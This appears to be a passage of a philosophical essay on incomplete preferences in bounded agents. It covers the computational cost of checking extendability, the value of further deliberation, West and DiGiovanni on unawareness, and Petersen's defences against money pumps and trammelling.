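An agent can quickly check whether a plain list of preferences could be completed. The search for cycles also works when there are ties, and its time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. The agent groups together options that it can reach from one another by following its judgements of the form "at least as high as". If it strictly prefers one option to another in the same group, there is a cycle, and otherwise a completion exists.

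Lotteries with known chances take more work, but fast methods exist for them too. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear inequalities, can search for the utilities that satisfy every stated preference by the largest possible margin. For the traveller's first two statements, the largest margin is 0.125, at b = 0.625. With the third statement it is about −0.017, and because this is negative, no utilities satisfy all three.

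Checking whether judgements about logically complex propositions are coherent is much harder. Suppose an agent gives probabilities to 20 statements built out of 50 yes/no facts with "and", "or" and "not". The facts have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, and the agent's judgements are coherent only if some probability distribution over these combinations agrees with all 20. The computer scientists Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the general problem of deciding whether such a distribution exists is NP-complete.

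Even a single preference can cause the difficulty. Suppose somebody offers the agent a free ticket that pays €1 if 50 coin tosses meet 200 conditions, such as "toss 3 is heads, or toss 17 is tails, or toss 40 is heads", and the agent prefers the ticket to nothing. This preference is coherent if some sequence of tosses meets all the conditions. If no sequence does, the ticket can never pay, and the agent has ranked one way of getting nothing above another. Existing programs would settle a case this small at once and can solve many far larger ones, but no known method is fast on every long list of conditions.

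Extendability is therefore a computationally feasible substitute for completeness when preferences are listed explicitly or concern lotteries with stated chances, but not in general when agents have opinions about logically complex matters or store their preferences in large CP-nets with circular dependences. If limited computation excuses these agents from completeness, it will sometimes excuse them from extendability as well, which is one form of the worry that premise (3) proves too much.

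An agent can avoid the check by building its preferences so that they always have a completion. For example, it can keep two utility functions and prefer one option to another only when neither function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. The average of the two functions provides a completion, as in the earlier table of Raz's careers. Another way to be coherent with little computation is to have very few preferences, since each additional judgement could conflict with the others.

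### Why not adopt one of the completions?

If any completion is good enough to show that an agent is rational, the agent could apparently adopt one and have complete preferences. This objection is stronger because checking whether a completion exists can also produce one. The search for cycles can produce an order that agrees with the whole list, with little extra computation. Linear programming gives the traveller a definite utility for Bangkok. If the 20 probability judgements are coherent, some probability function agrees with them and spreads its probability over at most 21 combinations of facts, and that function also gives a probability to every other statement about those facts. So an agent that has proved its preferences extendable in one of these ways already has a completion, and it can't cite lack of computation as its reason for not using it.

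A better reason is that completions differ in the choices they lead to. Nishimura and Ok measure how far a completion departs from the original preferences by going through every menu of options. For each menu S, let M(S, ≽) be the set of options that no other option on the menu beats, which are the ones the agent may choose. The distance between two rankings is

D(≽, ≽\*) = Σ |M(S, ≽) △ M(S, ≽\*)|

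where the sum runs over all menus and △ picks out the options that are in one of the two sets but not in both. A best complete approximation is a complete ranking at the smallest distance from the original.

In Raz's example, the person prefers being a lawyer with a raise to being a lawyer without one, and does not rank being a clarinettist against either. These original preferences allow either option from each of the first two menus below, and either the lawyer with a raise or the clarinettist from the third.

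| Place of the clarinettist | Raise or clarinet | No raise or clarinet | All three | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | clarinet | clarinet | clarinet | 3 |
| Level with the raise | either | clarinet | raise or clarinet | 1 |
| Between the two | raise | clarinet | raise | 3 |
| Level with no raise | raise | either | raise | 2 |
| Last | raise | no raise | raise | 3 |

All five rankings are coherent, but an agent that adopted the first would always become a clarinettist when it could, and one that adopted the last never would. These two agents would choose differently from every menu in the table. The spread can be wider with more options. The distances of the seven completions range from 3 to 7 in an example by Nishimura and Ok, which has three ranked options and a fourth unranked against all of them.

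Even the best approximation adds rankings that the agent has not stated. In the career example, it puts the clarinet level with the better-paid legal job and therefore strictly above the worse-paid one, though the agent has never ranked music above law. Nishimura and Ok also consider scores on two criteria, where the agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on both. The best complete approximation adds up the scores. Someone who rated jobs from 1 to 5 for salary and climate would then have to treat a job with a 5 and a 1 as equal to a job with two 3s, which requires an exchange rate between salary and climate that Simon's job seeker did without.

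The result can also depend on options that seem irrelevant. Nishimura and Ok prove that the best approximation is the completion with the largest index. The index is the sum, over all options, of 2 to the power of the number of options ranked no higher than that option (including itself). Putting the clarinet level with the raise gives 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, while any strict order of the three careers gives 8 + 4 + 2 = 14. This can change if the agent has more legal jobs to choose from, all worse than the one with the raise and all unranked against each other and the clarinet. With two worse jobs in total, putting the clarinet level with the raise gives the same index as putting it level with the worse jobs. With three or more, the best approximation moves the clarinet from the top to the bottom, level with the worse jobs, even though the agent has learned nothing about music.

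A different measure of distance would give different results but might not single out one completion. The more common measure counts disagreements over pairs, so every completion that ranks all the unranked pairs strictly is equally close to the original. The menu-based measure also fails to distinguish gaps from ties. It puts a distance of 0 between an agent that can't compare any two options and one that is indifferent between all of them, even though the two would respond differently to a small improvement in one option.

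Adopting a completion also destroys information that a bounded agent may need later. *Revising incomplete attitudes* distinguishes making up one's mind from changing it, and represents an agent with incomplete attitudes by a set of permissible probability and desirability functions. *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a similar picture, which it credits to Bradley, in which the members of the set are avatars. On this picture, an agent that makes up its mind can drop some avatars and keep the rest. If it had adopted one avatar's view from the start, it would have to reverse that view whenever later thought contradicted it, and it could no longer tell which of its rankings it had ever had a reason for.

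This reply works only against the proposal that an agent replace its original preferences with a completion. An agent with enough memory could keep its original preferences and consult a completion only when it has to choose. Nishimura and Ok's preference structures similarly separate sure judgements from forced choices. This may satisfy the objector, because such an agent would choose as if its preferences were complete. Whether the agent has reason to stick to one completion depends partly on what it could lose over several choices by switching.

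### Gaps that are too easy to excuse

Extendability also permits too many gaps. An agent that compares no option with any other satisfies it, since every complete ranking extends an empty one. It therefore allows an agent to have no preference between a comfortable bed and a night on a wet pavement.

Bradley would probably accept this, because he intends his principles to require only consistency and leaves it to the agent what to value. But then extendability is at most one part of a replacement for completeness. It would help to at least measure how serious an agent's gaps are. Nishimura and Ok suggest measuring indecisiveness by the distance from the agent's preferences to their best complete approximation, but this won't identify excessive gaps. The agent that compares nothing gets the same score as an agent with a complete strict ranking, because the first agent's preferences are at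 distance 0 from universal indifference and the second agent's ranking is at distance 0 from itself.

Adding closedness to the rule would deal with the woman who hasn't noticed that oatmeal beats toast. But it would also require agents to accept every remote consequence of their judgements, which brings back the demand for logical omniscience. A more reasonable addition would require an agent to close a gap when doing so is easy and enough depends on it. The translator, for example, can't rank her contracts if she stops at two payoffs, but finds that B is worth €6,000 more if she goes on to four. Her preferences are extendable either way, so extendability alone gives her no reason to go on.

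## When more thinking about a comparison is worth its cost

Whether the translator should keep comparing the contracts depends on what she could gain and what the extra work would cost her. She roughly estimates that contract A is worth €15,000–€25,000 and contract B €21,000–€31,000. She can therefore lose at most €4,000 by signing B now, which would happen if A were worth €25,000 and B €21,000. If working through the contracts again would cost her more than that in lost earnings, she should sign B and leave the comparison unfinished.

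Economists have reasoned like this for a century. In a 1921 footnote, Frank Knight discussed a boy gathering berries who doesn't estimate utilities before he picks a few more. Knight approved, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) finds this wording almost incoherent, since behaviour can't be irrational if it is rational to adopt it. To avoid the paradox, we need a standard of rationality that accounts for the time and effort of thinking.

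### Thinking as an action with a price

The statistician I. J. Good proposed such a standard. According to *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), he pointed out in 1952 that an agent may sometimes prefer a worse method because it takes less computation. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary "Type I" rationality from "Type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

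The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) applied this idea to single steps of thinking. They treated a computation as an action that changes what the agent knows, and asked whether it improves the agent's later choice by more than it costs. The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | result of c)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost(c)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of option a on the agent's present estimates, and U(a | result of c) is its expected utility after the agent sees the result. The first term takes the expected utility of the option that would look best after each possible result, and averages over those results. As *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) notes, this is closely related to the value of information in ordinary decision theory.

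Suppose option A is worth 10 and thinking costs 1. The agent knows that option B will turn out to have one of two values, each with a probability of one half:

| B's possible values | Best choice without thinking | Average after thinking | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or 6 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 or 9 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 or 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

In the top row, the agent takes B if it turns out to be worth 14 and otherwise takes A, so it gets 12 on average and should think. In the middle row, thinking would add 0.5 but subtract 1, so the agent should just take one of the options. In the bottom row, B could turn out to be worth 9 or only 1, but A is better either way, so thinking has no value because it can't change the choice.

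Difficult comparisons are often the least important. When two options are nearly equal, it can take a lot of work to find out which is better, but the agent loses little by getting it wrong. But a difficult comparison can also be important. Liu's regulator can face a test result from which she would learn a great deal about the drug if she could interpret it, and there may be no fast way to interpret it.

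The formula can also give the wrong answer when an agent looks only one step ahead. Let A be worth 10 again, and let B be worth 8 plus two unknown parts, each equally likely to be +2 or −2. If the agent works out only one part, its estimate of B becomes 10 or 6, neither of which is better than A, so the formula gives that step a value of zero. But if the first part is +2, working out the second will reveal whether B is worth 12 or 8, so the two steps together gain 0.5 on average. If each step subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result and the agent stops when the first part is −2, the steps subtract only 0.3 on average. An agent that values one step at a time would never start. Finding the best sequence of steps is intractable in general, so programs have to approximate it.

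*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's approach to AI agents that operate software through on-screen windows and buttons. Such an agent can reason, run a solver, gather evidence or check its results, but each of these delays the task. Some of these steps are not purely internal, because the agent may have to act on its environment to make an observation.

The table complicates any attempt to use the formula to defend preference gaps. In the top two rows, A and B have the same expected value, 10. An agent that had to choose at once and went by these estimates would be indifferent, and a bonus of 0.1 on A would make it choose A. So its disposition to choose has no gap, even though it hasn't judged which option is really better. A defender of completeness can accept everything Good says, because a Type II agent can have a complete ranking of a larger menu that includes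 "think first".

The translator's case is different if she has only ranges and no probabilities within them. The ranges show that a cost above €4,000 is too high, but they don't settle whether she should keep thinking at a cost of €3,000. She could decide by the worst case, one approach that *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* suggests, but she would need a reason to use that rule. The cost of thinking can therefore justify leaving a comparison unfinished, but it produces a gap in the agent's choices only if the agent also lacks an estimate of how the comparison would turn out.

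### Deciding how long to decide

Using the formula takes thought too. To fill in the table, the agent had to estimate how far apart the options might be, how likely each result was and what thinking would cost. Deciding whether that work was worthwhile would take further estimates. Weatherson quotes the economist John Conlisk's 1996 description of this regress. Let P be the original decision and F(P) the same decision with the cost of thinking about it included. Solving F(P) also takes thought, and including that cost gives F(F(P)), and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) concludes from this regress that reasoning about the costs of reasoning can't be an adequate model of bounded rationality.

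Deciding how much to think about a problem P is itself a problem, F(P), and deciding how much to think about F(P) is another, F(F(P)). Conlisk suggested that we can ignore these problems after three or four levels because they become so convoluted. Weatherson objects that a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences, and that F(F(P)) may be harder to solve than P.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the regress a formal treatment. Suppose someone can take $100 or an amount that depends on a 500-digit number: nothing if the number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. He can see the number, but he doesn't know which amount he would get. Lipman models his ignorance by letting him consider both answers possible, even though one of them is logically impossible. The model then grows in stages:

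1. The agent has a set of actions and is uncertain which is best.
2. We add every procedure for computing something before he acts, such as testing the number on a calculator. He may be uncertain about these procedures too, because he doesn't know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits.
3. We add every procedure for reducing that new uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, along with whatever uncertainty he has about those procedures.
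4. We repeat this until a stage adds nothing new.

It isn't obvious that such a stage exists. Even all the finite stages together usually leave something out, such as a procedure that starts with a computation from stage 2, continues with one from stage 3, and so on. Lipman therefore continues the construction with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. He proves that some stage is eventually complete if there is a bound, possibly infinite, on how many layers of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The agent's options at that stage already include every way of thinking about those options, so he can take whichever seems best to him without facing a further level.

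Lipman's result answers the charge that it is inconsistent to model limited agents as choosing the best procedure for deciding. It gives no guidance on how long to think, because the modeler, not the agent, constructs the stages, and the proof shows that a complete stage exists without showing how to find it. Lipman also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. For simplicity he represents them by a utility function, although the existence of a complete stage requires almost none of that structure. If the agent's first impressions did not rank every pair of options, the agent might reach that stage with several options left and none that seemed best, so the result does not support the assumption that preferences are complete.

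Weatherson's own answer is that an agent only has to do what the solution to F(P) recommends, and not by accident. It doesn't have to work out the solution. In his example, David is buying groceries. He takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is badly damaged, but he opens a carton of eggs to look for cracks. Canned food is rarely bad and hard to check, whereas eggs are easy to check. David doesn't calculate any of this but follows habits that suit the shop.

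Russell (2017) presents a similar idea in *Defining Intelligence*. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, will do better than the rest in the environments the machine is meant for. Russell says we should aim for this "bounded optimal" program, which the machine can run without knowing that it is the best.

This stops the regress for the agent, but somebody still has to find the program or the habit. David can't tell by introspection whether his habits are good. The economist Miles Kimball suggested that once in a long while, people might work out how carefully to think about a recurring decision. Weatherson replies that people have better uses for their time, and that David is rational if he already behaves as he would after such reflection. This may be true, but it doesn't much help somebody facing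 an unfamiliar decision, who has no suitable habits yet.

### Fixed rules for stopping

In practice, agents often use a simple rule to decide when to stop thinking. The best-known example is Simon's satisficing, in which the agent takes the first option that is good enough. If the threshold for "good enough" is well chosen, satisficing can give the same results as weighing costs and benefits. In Simon's example of a house sale, suppose that offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must pay something to wait for each new one. If her threshold is r thousand dollars, one more offer will exceed it by an average of (20 − r)²/20 thousand dollars, counting the excess as zero for offers below r. The best threshold is the one at which this average gain equals the cost of waiting. Simon's figure of $15,000 is right if waiting for each offer costs her $1,250. If it costs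 only $200, she should hold out for $18,000.

The seller can follow such a rule without knowing the formula, but how well it works depends on the level chosen. Suppose the translator will sign any contract that she is sure is worth at least €15,000. If she reads contract A first, she signs it without opening B and misses out on €6,000. If her level is €20,000, she rejects A, because she can be sure only of €15,000, and accepts B. She doesn't compare the two contracts in either case. Satisficing can therefore leave two options unranked even when the agent could easily have ranked them.

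Psychologists have also looked for drawbacks of maximizing beyond the time and effort it takes. Weatherson cites a study by Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in which people who tried to find the best possible job got higher salaries but were less satisfied. He is cautious about this research because the difference disappeared under another way of separating maximizers from satisficers. Even if the difference is real, a maximizer might not become happier by switching to satisficing.

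### Considerations that nobody has thought of

Stopping rules work best when an agent has some idea of how much more thinking could change its judgment. In 2026 Anthony DiGiovanni and Ben West disagreed about whether we have any such idea when we try to do as much good as possible, counting everyone's interests equally. The relevant consequences of our actions then extend far into the future, and we have thought of many of them only vaguely or not at all, which DiGiovanni calls unawareness.

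DiGiovanni argues that to justify preferring A to B on these grounds, we need to expect that an idealized version of ourselves who could add up all the consequences would assign A the higher expected value. But past discoveries have repeatedly reversed the apparent value of an action. For example, a campaign against eating beef seems to reduce suffering, until we consider that people may eat more chicken instead and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. By a "pessimistic induction", more such reversals will probably follow. DiGiovanni concludes that the expected values are too imprecise to rank the actions and that we should suspend judgment. Many important comparisons would then be preference gaps.

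Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, replies that this sort of unawareness is unfinished computation. If someone already knew the facts about diets and farms, the argument about beef only gives her the result of a calculation she hadn't done. The question is then how likely further calculation is to reverse her present ranking, and West thinks she can put a limit on that probability.

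Let v be her current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let V\* be the estimate she would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that she can't predict the direction in which more thinking will move her estimate. If she could foresee that it would go down, she should lower it now, since otherwise a bookmaker who knew her schedule could make money from the predictable change. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. Let R be the total squared movement that she expects in her estimate from now on. R is then also the variance of V\* around v, and a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

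P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

where P(flip) is the probability that V\* has the opposite sign to v.

For example, the midpoints of the translator's ranges put contract B €6,000 ahead, so v = 6. If R = 4, she expects her estimate to move by roughly €2,000. Then v²/R = 9, and the probability that A is really better is at most 1/10. If R = 36, then v²/R = 1 and the limit rises to 1/2. These limits cover the worst case, and if V\* were normally distributed, the probabilities would be about 0.1% and 16%.

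A low probability of reversal is not the same as a good reason to stop, because it ignores both the stakes and the cost of thinking. The same two numbers also limit what thinking could gain. With v > 0, reflection helps only when V\* is negative, and under West's assumptions the average gain can't be more than

½ · (√(v² + R) − v)

| v | R | Limit on P(flip) | Limit on the gain from all further thinking |
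|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 10% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 36 | 50% | 1.24 |
| 0 | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

The bottom two rows show the earlier case, in which A is worth 10 and B is better or worse than A by 4 in one row and by 1 in the other. West's inequality does not show that P(flip) is small in either row, so an agent that waited for P(flip) to become small would keep thinking. The limit on the gain shows that the agent should stop if B can differ from A by only 1 and thinking costs 1.

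Both limits depend on R, which the agent has to estimate from its experience so far. West assumes that people tend to think first of the considerations they find most important. For example, somebody choosing between two research projects starts with how long each will take and how useful the results will be, and only much later asks which one her friend Bob would find cooler. If the considerations get smaller in this way, she can use the movement she has already seen to estimate how much remains. A large surprise late on should make her raise her estimate of R and keep thinking.

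West offers some evidence for this assumption. If it were false, we should find many cases in which people thought hard about a question and only much later noticed a decisive consideration they could have worked out from what they already knew. He thinks such cases are rare and that most striking reversals came from new facts, but he admits that persuasive data is hard to collect and calls his impression anecdotal.

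West's other example is chess, where all unawareness is computational because unlimited calculation would reveal every consequence of a move. A beginner may see that capturing with a bishop wins a pawn, but miss that a pinned knight makes the capture a blunder. The chess engine Stockfish determines when to stop searching partly by how often its top-ranked move has changed. In West's illustration, a knight move ranks first until the 16th round of search, when a bishop move overtakes it and the engine therefore extends its search. The knight move regains first place in the 18th round, and after it has ranked first for three rounds in a row, the engine stops and plays it. West regards this as a practical use of pessimistic induction, since the more often the top move has changed, the less the engine relies on the current one.

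A commenter, Pedro Afonso, replied that such rules work in chess because developers have trained modern engines on huge numbers of games, so new positions resemble familiar ones. He added that engines can fail spectacularly in unfamiliar conditions, and that we can't assume the future will resemble the past. West answered that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate of R depends on familiar conditions and deserves some scepticism. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked whether the argument would still work if a player couldn't see the opponent's pieces. West said the inequality would still hold, but suggested testing an engine with different settings for how many reversals count as "many". He would consider the analogy weaker if the engine played well only with finely tuned settings.

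Afonso's objection seems right, though limited. The inequality gives a limit on the probability of reversal for a given value of R, but it doesn't provide that value. An engine's designers can test their stopping rule against the results of millions of games, but nobody has a comparable record of how attempts to improve the far future turned out.

West's assumptions also leave out two of DiGiovanni's concerns. One is that reflection may never reach the verdict DiGiovanni has in mind. If Bob later becomes a powerful politician, his opinion may turn out to matter more than anything else. West responds that the researcher was still right, by her own model of the world, to put Bob's opinion last, however inaccurate that model was. But DiGiovanni asks about an idealized self that could take all the consequences into account, and a small R means only that the researcher expects her own estimate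 to settle down. West accepts that his argument doesn't show that the researcher's information is good, or even that R will be small.

The other concern is that West starts from a single number v, whereas DiGiovanni denies that we have one. In the earlier table for Raz's careers, the lawyer is 4 units ahead of the clarinettist on one utility function and 5 behind on the other. Even if no further thought could change either figure, so that R = 0 for both, the sign of v would still depend on which function we used. West's inequality therefore applies to unresolved comparisons but not to lasting gaps, where the imprecision would remain after any amount of reflection.

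### Choosing before the gap is closed

An agent that stops thinking about a comparison may still have to choose. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find it very plausible that when the outcomes are certain, the agent must not choose an option that is worse than another available one. Suppose someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, even if the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. She may do either, but she may not pay the higher fare if she can still travel at the lower one.

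Bales and colleagues also endorse the argument that finite agents can't maintain coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes. They don't expect it to persuade defenders of standard theory, so they try to show what a workable alternative theory would look like. They think it must respect a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an action if its result is no worse than that of any other action, however the world turns out.

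Competitiveness conflicts with Caspar Hare's prospectism, a theory based on the coherent completions of an agent's preferences. Imagine that a coin toss has put Raz's legal career in one of two sealed envelopes and the clarinettist's career in the other. The left envelope also contains a bonus worth 1 unit on both utility functions. The left envelope has an expected utility of 9 on the first function and 7.5 on the second, while the right has 8 and 6.5. Since the left envelope is better on both functions, prospectism requires the agent to take it. But whichever career is in the right envelope, it is not worse than the other career with the bonus, so Competitiveness permits the agent to take the right envelope.

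If the gap exists only because the agent hasn't finished comparing the options, the case for taking the bonus is very strong. The agent then has a single utility function that it hasn't fully worked out, and it knows that the left envelope is better on every candidate for that function. If the gap would remain after any amount of thought, the agent has no such function to discover, and the dispute is harder to settle. A rule for choosing across gaps may therefore have to treat the two kinds differently, even though an agent that has stopped thinking often can't tell which kind it has.

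Putting off the decision is sensible only if the new facts or extra time to think are worth the wait. The translator could ask the publishers for another week and go through the contracts again. Raz's would-be clarinettist may gain nothing from a week's delay if he has already considered everything relevant.

An agent can also use a default, such as keeping what it has or taking the nearest item, as David does with the chickpeas. This saves effort, but it lets whoever arranges the options influence the choice. If one publisher had sent its contract as an automatic renewal, the translator would have ended up with that contract by default, whatever it was worth.

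If "preference" just means whatever an agent chooses, an agent who picks an option automatically prefers it, even if he picked by tossing a coin. But if a preference is supposed to guide or explain choices, picking doesn't seem to create one. Weatherson mentions a suggestion by the philosopher James Joyce that people *choose* when their utilities settle the matter and merely *pick* when there is a tie. We can extend the distinction to gaps. Suppose the would-be clarinettist tosses a coin and puts his name down for law school. A clerk then offers, for €10, to make sure nobody moves his name to the conservatoire's list. If he still sees no reason to pay, the toss has ended his deliberation without giving him a preference. David's pick didn't give him a preference either, since if he later learned that the can behind his was fresher, he could agree that it had been the better one without changing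 his mind about anything.

A preference may still develop after the choice. After three years of law school, the lawyer might refuse to switch even for a large sum. But by then he is comparing a career he has trained for to one he would have to start from scratch, so his refusal doesn't show that he preferred law when he picked it.

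## What it costs a limited agent to keep its gaps safe over many choices

Picking across a gap does no obvious harm when an agent chooses only once. Over several choices, though, its picks can leave it with something it ranks below what it started with.

Suppose the translator has signed contract A with the bonus of €1,000, which we can call A+. She can still handle only two payoffs, so she prefers A+ to A but can't rank contract B against either. A broker then offers her two trades:

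1. She may exchange A+ for B. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. She may then exchange B for A without the bonus. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

If she accepts both, she loses €1,000 for certain, and she can see this without understanding B any better. If she tosses a coin over each offer, she makes both trades one time in four. After ten such rounds with different contracts, there is a 94% chance that she has lost at least once.

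However, nothing forces her to trade. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) distinguishes series of trades that an agent's preferences compel from those they only permit. An agent can avoid the compelled kind without foresight if its preferences have no cycle containing a strict preference. To avoid the permitted kind, it needs a further rule, which a limited agent must be able to follow with the resources it has.

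The least demanding rule is to trade only for something strictly better. It takes one comparison per offer and no memory, and if preferences are transitive, every trade is an improvement. But if the translator starts with plain A, and the broker offers her B for A and then A+ for B, she refuses the first trade and never gets the bonus. The rule also gives her no guidance if her contract has run out and she has nothing to keep.

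### Remembering what the agent has turned down

A second defence uses memory. The agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down, unless every option on offer is. After exchanging A+ for B, the translator writes down A+. When the broker offers A, she sees that it is worse than A+ and keeps B. If B's publisher then goes bankrupt and the only alternative to A is no contract, the exception lets her take A.

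The record grows with each choice, and she has to check each new option against it. If she keeps everything, she may have to compare every pair of options, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons for a million options. She can shorten the record by leaving out A once A+ is in it, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+. The record then never needs more than w entries, where w is the size of the largest group of options in which she ranks no two. Each new option takes at most w comparisons, so n options take at most w · n.

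Computer scientists have studied nearly the same task. In *Sorting and Selection in Posets*, Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues (2007) gave a randomized method for finding all the options that no other option beats, which takes about (w + 1)/2 comparisons per option on average. *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets* (2026) proves that, for a fixed w and many options, no randomized method that is always right can do much better. For a million options and w = 10, the randomized method averages about 5.5 million comparisons, and the simple record takes at most 10 million. The translator should plan for the larger figure, because she receives offers one by one and can't choose which options to compare next. That is still fewer than the roughly 18.5 million comparisons it takes to sort a million options into a complete ranking.

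The number w can be enormous. Suppose the house buyer prefers one house to another only if it has all the other's desirable features and at least one more. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible houses with exactly 25 of the 50 features, and she can't rank any two of them. But her record can't be longer than the list of houses she has turned down, so after 200 viewings, the next house takes at most 200 comparisons.

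Forgetting is more dangerous. Suppose an agent remembers only the last two options it gave up, and it doesn't rank B, C and D against one another or against A or A+. It trades A+ for B, B for C and C for D, and by then has forgotten A+. It may then accept A, which is worse than A+. Remembering more options only means that the trader needs more steps, unless the agent can remember w of them.

These counts also assume that the agent can make each comparison. If it stores its preferences in a large CP-net, checking whether a new option is worse than an old one can be intractable. Daskalakis and colleagues also treat incomparability as a permanent feature of a pair, whereas in ordinary sorting it only means that the order is not yet known. Their figures therefore fit lasting gaps best. An agent with unresolved comparisons may have to recheck its record whenever it thinks further.

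The memory rule still depends only on the past. It stops the translator from going from A+ to A, but it doesn't require her to accept B on the way from A to A+.

### Planning the whole series

An agent has to look ahead to catch such gains. Petersen's rule for this, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule for single choices by Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's agent first drops every option that is worse than another. It then drops any option it ranks equal to a dropped one, and repeats this step until no more options drop out. The woman who ranks oatmeal above cereal and cereal equal to toast drops cereal and then toast, even if she hasn't noticed that oatmeal ranks above toast.

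Petersen's agent applies this to plans. At each decision it does the following:

1. It lists every plan still open to it. A plan says what to do at each later decision, whatever happens in between.
2. It removes plans by Bradley's rule.
3. From the rest, it removes any plan that was less choiceworthy at an earlier stage than another remaining plan.
4. It takes any plan that is left and carries out the first step.

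At the start, the translator's plans lead to A+, B or A. She removes the plan that leads to A, because A+ is better, and may follow either of the others. Suppose she trades for B. A+ is now out of reach, and step 2 no longer removes A because she can't rank it against B. Step 3 removes it, because B was acceptable at the start and A was not. So here too she has to remember something, either her earlier verdicts or the plan she adopted.

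Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed from the start. This also holds when there are chance events, if the agent's preferences stay fixed. If the agent simply makes a new plan at each decision, the result also requires that the probability of each event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition isn't needed if the agent reasons backwards from the last decision.

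The theorems apply to trees of any finite size, but they don't account for the work of planning. With two options at each of 30 steps, there are 2³⁰ plans, or about 1.07 billion. Chance events make the number grow much faster, because a plan needs instructions for every outcome. With a coin toss after each decision, five two-way decisions give 2³¹ plans, or about 2.1 billion. With 30 such decisions, the number of plans has more than 300 million digits.

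An agent can avoid listing all these plans by working backward from the last decisions and discarding bad partial plans early. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies this method for agents with a set of probability functions. An agent with exact probabilities and utilities can replace each later part of the tree with one number, its expected utility, but an agent with gaps has to carry forward every partial plan that no other beats.

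Their example is a walk in the Lake District. The walker can take a waterproof or not, and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast, which makes six plans. She isn't sure of her probabilities and can't rank the two plans without the newspaper. If she buys it, she should take the waterproof when the forecast is rain and leave it behind when the forecast is dry, so only three plans reach the final comparison. If buying the newspaper lowers her utility by half a unit, buying it and following the forecast is better than both other plans.

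Early pruning is safe only if a partial plan that loses in its own part of the tree can't belong to an acceptable plan for the whole, as *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) explains. According to Huntley and Troffaes, pruning works when the agent drops a plan only if another has higher expected utility on every probability function. Pruning can change the answer when the agent instead drops a plan whose best value is below another's worst. The translator's method resembles this second rule, so she can't assume pruning is safe. Even where it is safe, it may save little work, because an agent with many gaps has few partial plans to discard.

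### Whether repeated choice removes the gaps

If a defence protected an agent by gradually filling all its preference gaps, the agent would end up with complete preferences in practice. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and considers three situations.

Petersen argues that an agent that knows what decisions may come keeps all its gaps, because it chooses among whole plans at the start. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards either. Once it sets off, we can predict what it will reach, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. This claim rests on a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

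Suppose instead that further decisions come as a surprise but involve only outcomes that were already available. Petersen proves that choices which were arbitrary before remain so. In the remaining case, the surprise brings new outcomes, and a gap may no longer leave the agent free to choose either option. Suppose the translator chooses B over A+, expecting no more offers, and the broker then unexpectedly offers A. Petersen extends the rule to forbid taking something worse than an option she knowingly passed up, which is the memory rule again. Because A is worse than A+, she must keep B every time, as if she preferred it to A.

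Petersen also proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and none in different classes. For example, someone might compare jobs by salary within a city but never across cities. However many surprises there are, the choice between the best jobs in the different cities always stays arbitrary. With four cities, at least four options keep their gaps. (The proof leaves out chance events.)

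The condition on classes is very demanding. The translator can't rank A against B, but she ranks both above a contract that pays nothing. If comparisons had to stay within classes, the unpaid contract would put A and B in the same class, so she could compare them. Most everyday gaps have some terrible option below both sides, so this limit doesn't cover them. Another of Petersen's results also excludes chance events but requires only that preferences be transitive. It protects gaps between options that nothing else beats, but not the gap between A and B, since A+ is better than A.

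Commenters on the post had doubts about the rule even for decisions the agent foresees. One objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that agree with the plan. On this view, the rule just moves all the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan. Another considered an agent that has A and can trade it for B and then B for A+. If the agent foresees both trades, it must either pass up a sure gain or deliberately trade A for B despite the gap between them. If it makes the trade, its choice between A and B is no longer arbitrary.

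Petersen replied that one choice reveals little about preferences. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B may take A+ next time. If we described it as indifferent between A+ and B, we would predict that it always takes B+, an improved version of B, from a menu of A+, B and B+. But it may still take A+ from that menu.

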